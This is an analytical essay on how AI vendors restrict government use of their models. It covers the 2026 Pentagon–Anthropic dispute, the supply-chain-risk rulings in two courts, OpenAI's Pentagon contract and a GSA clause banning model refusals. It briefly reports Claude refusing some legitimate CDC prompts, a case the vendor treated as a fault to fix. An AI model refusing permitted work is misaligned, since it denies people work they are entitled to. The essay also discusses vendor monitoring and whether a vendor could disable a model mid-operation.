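US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and added more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The added AI might catch an outdated image, but it would also make officers depend on another automated system unless they had time to examine the evidence themselves.

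NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary in a letter about the risks of a rapid rewrite (Gallego, 2026). The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would go further than the 2023 directive by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This rule would cover planning software whether or not it counts as a weapon system, but NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't define the required judgement. The bill would also bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States.

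## Limits set by AI companies and "any lawful use" contracts

An AI company can refuse to let an agency use its model for something the law allows. Anthropic's terms for the US military prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In 2026 the Pentagon barred the company from defence work after it refused to drop these limits. A federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel ban under another statute.

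### How a vendor can limit its customers

A vendor can write a usage policy that limits what customers may do with a model. It can train the model to refuse some requests, or run separate software that detects and blocks them. It can also control access by turning a customer away, closing an account or withholding a new model.

A model's refusal works even if the vendor never learns of the request, but it can block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A usage policy is less likely to obstruct anyone by accident, but it does nothing until someone notices a violation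 and acts on it.

Microsoft enforced its terms against part of the Israeli military in 2025. That August, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report and that the company had disabled some of the storage and AI services involved. The company said it had relied on its own business records and not looked at the customer's content.

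Microsoft could do this because it ran the service. But it had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year without finding a violation, and it acted only after journalists published the details. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved the recordings and planned to store them with Amazon, so the surveillance probably continued.

### When the model comes through an integrator

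A vendor has less control when its model reaches an agency inside another company's product. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through partners' platforms since March 2025. Palantir is an integrator, a firm that builds other companies' technology into a larger product, and its Maven system includes Claude.

Anthropic's partners had to accept its usage policy for military work, so the limits passed down the contracting chain. But the California court found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once it is installed. Claude Gov has monitoring software that scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. If the Pentagon broke the policy, Anthropic might learn of it only from a partner or the press. It could then complain,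 take legal action or withhold its next model.

A vendor that can't monitor its model has to ask customers how they use it, and a customer may take the question as a threat. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The Pentagon still cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

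### From negotiation to blacklist

For about two years, the limits on Claude caused no serious trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for military customers, who could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

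In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a term lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the vendor's usage policy prohibits it.

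Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

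The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

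Formal notice of the designation arrived on 4 March. The Pentagon relied on section 3252 of the US military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the memorandum justifying the designation. On the morning of the notice, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here," but no agreement followed.

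Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under the 2018 Act. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. The injunction didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch suppliers lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the financial risk to one company was "relatively contained" and were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

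### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. The Pentagon's memorandum said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, and that the Pentagon had not explained why milder measures wouldn't work. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

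The Pentagon's main technical argument was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, as Michael had warned in his memorandum. By then, the government had offered no evidence of this in court and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The D.C. Circuit nonetheless voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the 2018 Act. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

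| | Section 3252, California court | 2018 Act, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Bad motive | Necessary, because the law targets covert attacks | Unnecessary |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No, because the Pentagon acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
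| Notice | Anthropic should have had it first | Notice afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had to move quickly |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside | Court left the designation in force |

The courts' conclusions conflict partly because the statutes differ. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about section 3252, whose definition is narrower. But the two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, which doesn't depend on either definition. The evidence about motive is hard to separate because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the government's position in the same public statement. Judge Lin was also reviewing a wider set of measures, including Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, and a failed negotiation does little to explain those.

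The courts also took different views of future models. Anthropic can't change an installed model, but it decides how to train the next one. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said AI would be "totally different" in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He later wrote for the majority that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber". Judge Lin had answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. Tests can miss problems, so the majority's concern is reasonable, but it applies to every company that trains its own models, including those the Pentagon would use instead of Anthropic.

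Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate", which appears in the Act beside words such as "sabotage", means deliberate and deceptive interference. In her view, the Act doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Henderson's reading of the Act seems better, because if openly refusing a use counts as manipulation, any usage limit probably would too.

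The ruling could therefore affect companies that have never dealt with the Pentagon directly. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. An integrator may now prefer a model with no usage limits, since a dispute over limits could force it to rebuild its product. The Pentagon's order gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude from their systems and extended the ban to contractors.

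On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In California, the government had appealed against the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The August judgment didn't affect the designation under the 2018 Act.

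### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that it is under democratic control and Anthropic's executives are not. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that stays in a critical system while reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

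Terms such as "mass surveillance" are vague, and officers may need to know during an operation whether a use is allowed. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. A commander who might have to call a supplier during an attack still has a legitimate complaint.

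Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decline work, especially work it thinks its product can't do safely. It told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, which a manufacturer should be able to judge. Its argument about surveillance was partly political. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Knowing how to build a model gives a company no special authority over what surveillance law should be, but it doesn't need that authority to decline a contract. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

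Hegseth called Anthropic's position a "veto". The word overstates the company's power if the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised these concerns. It would be more accurate if only one model could do the job, or if contractors had built Claude so deeply into their systems that they couldn't replace it quickly. The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and even to keep Claude out of its contractors' military systems, but it doesn't justify telling those contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

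Another weakness in the argument for vendor limits is that a company can change its usage policy whenever it likes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. The limits also left some people unprotected, since the surveillance ban covered only Americans.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. It published some of the wording, which allows use for all lawful purposes and then lists legal limits. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and other existing rules.

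The first version also barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, but it tied that ban to those same rules. This added very little, because the agencies already believe that the rules let them buy personal data. After criticism, OpenAI announced amendments in early March. The new text says that the Pentagon will not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, and that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

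The reference to purchased data matters because no federal statute contains a comparable ban. If the Pentagon bought phone location data and asked OpenAI's model to identify the people at a march, it would probably violate the amended text even if the purchase and the analysis were lawful. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still permit some tracking of Americans. An analyst looking for foreign agents in a purchased dataset might also get the movements of thousands of Americans, and the Pentagon could call that incidental. The amended limit also begins with a statement that it is consistent with applicable law, which a government lawyer might read to mean that it prohibits only what the law already forbids.

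OpenAI says it has better ways to enforce its terms than Anthropic had. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve its own security-cleared staff. Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. But he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, and a vendor that can observe and block requests has more control than one that can do neither. That vendor may also look more like the kind of supplier the D.C. Circuit worried about, because it could actually interrupt the service.

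### What the word "lawful" adds

A term limiting the government to lawful uses mostly repeats what the law already requires. It may give the vendor a contractual reason to object or withdraw if the agency breaks the law, but only if the vendor finds out. The people under surveillance normally can't enforce the contract.

An "any lawful use" term also lets the agency's own lawyers decide what is lawful until a court rules otherwise. They have long considered purchases of personal data lawful, though *Chatrie* makes that doubtful for phone location data. The contract therefore restricts surveillance only as far as the law does. A vendor whose contract explicitly banned mass surveillance would at least have a ground for refusing uses that the agency considered lawful.

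Policies are easier to change than statutes. Pentagon officials can rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons without Congress's approval, and the White House told them in June to update it. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. The published text partly supports this, because it cites the 2023 directive by date. But the main sentence on weapons refers to whatever "Department policy" requires, without a date. If a new directive required less human control, the Pentagon could argue that the contract now required less too.

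A change in the law can also make an "any lawful use" term stricter. If a court held that police and military agencies need a warrant to buy phone location data, every such contract would immediately stop covering warrantless purchases, without renegotiation.

### A clause for the rest of the government

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar term for civilian agencies in March 2026. Its draft clause gave the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. It also prohibited the system from refusing to produce answers or analysis because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

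The ban on refusals went further than the Pentagon's term, because it covered how the model behaves as well as what the contract permits. It would also have been hard to apply, because the agency could not tell from a refusal alone whether the cause was company policy, overcautious training or a misunderstood question. Anthropic treated the refusals in the public health agency's case as a fault to fix, but a vendor that designed its model to refuse mass surveillance would presumably not see those refusals as a fault.

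The draft would have made contractors responsible for the AI companies that supplied them and given the government's terms priority over conflicting commercial ones. A reseller that had accepted Anthropic's usage policy would have had to promise to allow government uses that the policy prohibited. It would have needed new terms from Anthropic or a different model to avoid breaching one of its contracts. Rules that apply down a supply chain usually extend restrictions to contractors, but this one would have removed restrictions instead.

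GSA revised the March draft in June, and the terms took effect in October. How much a vendor can still refuse depends on whether those terms, like the March draft, ban refusals and take priority over commercial terms.
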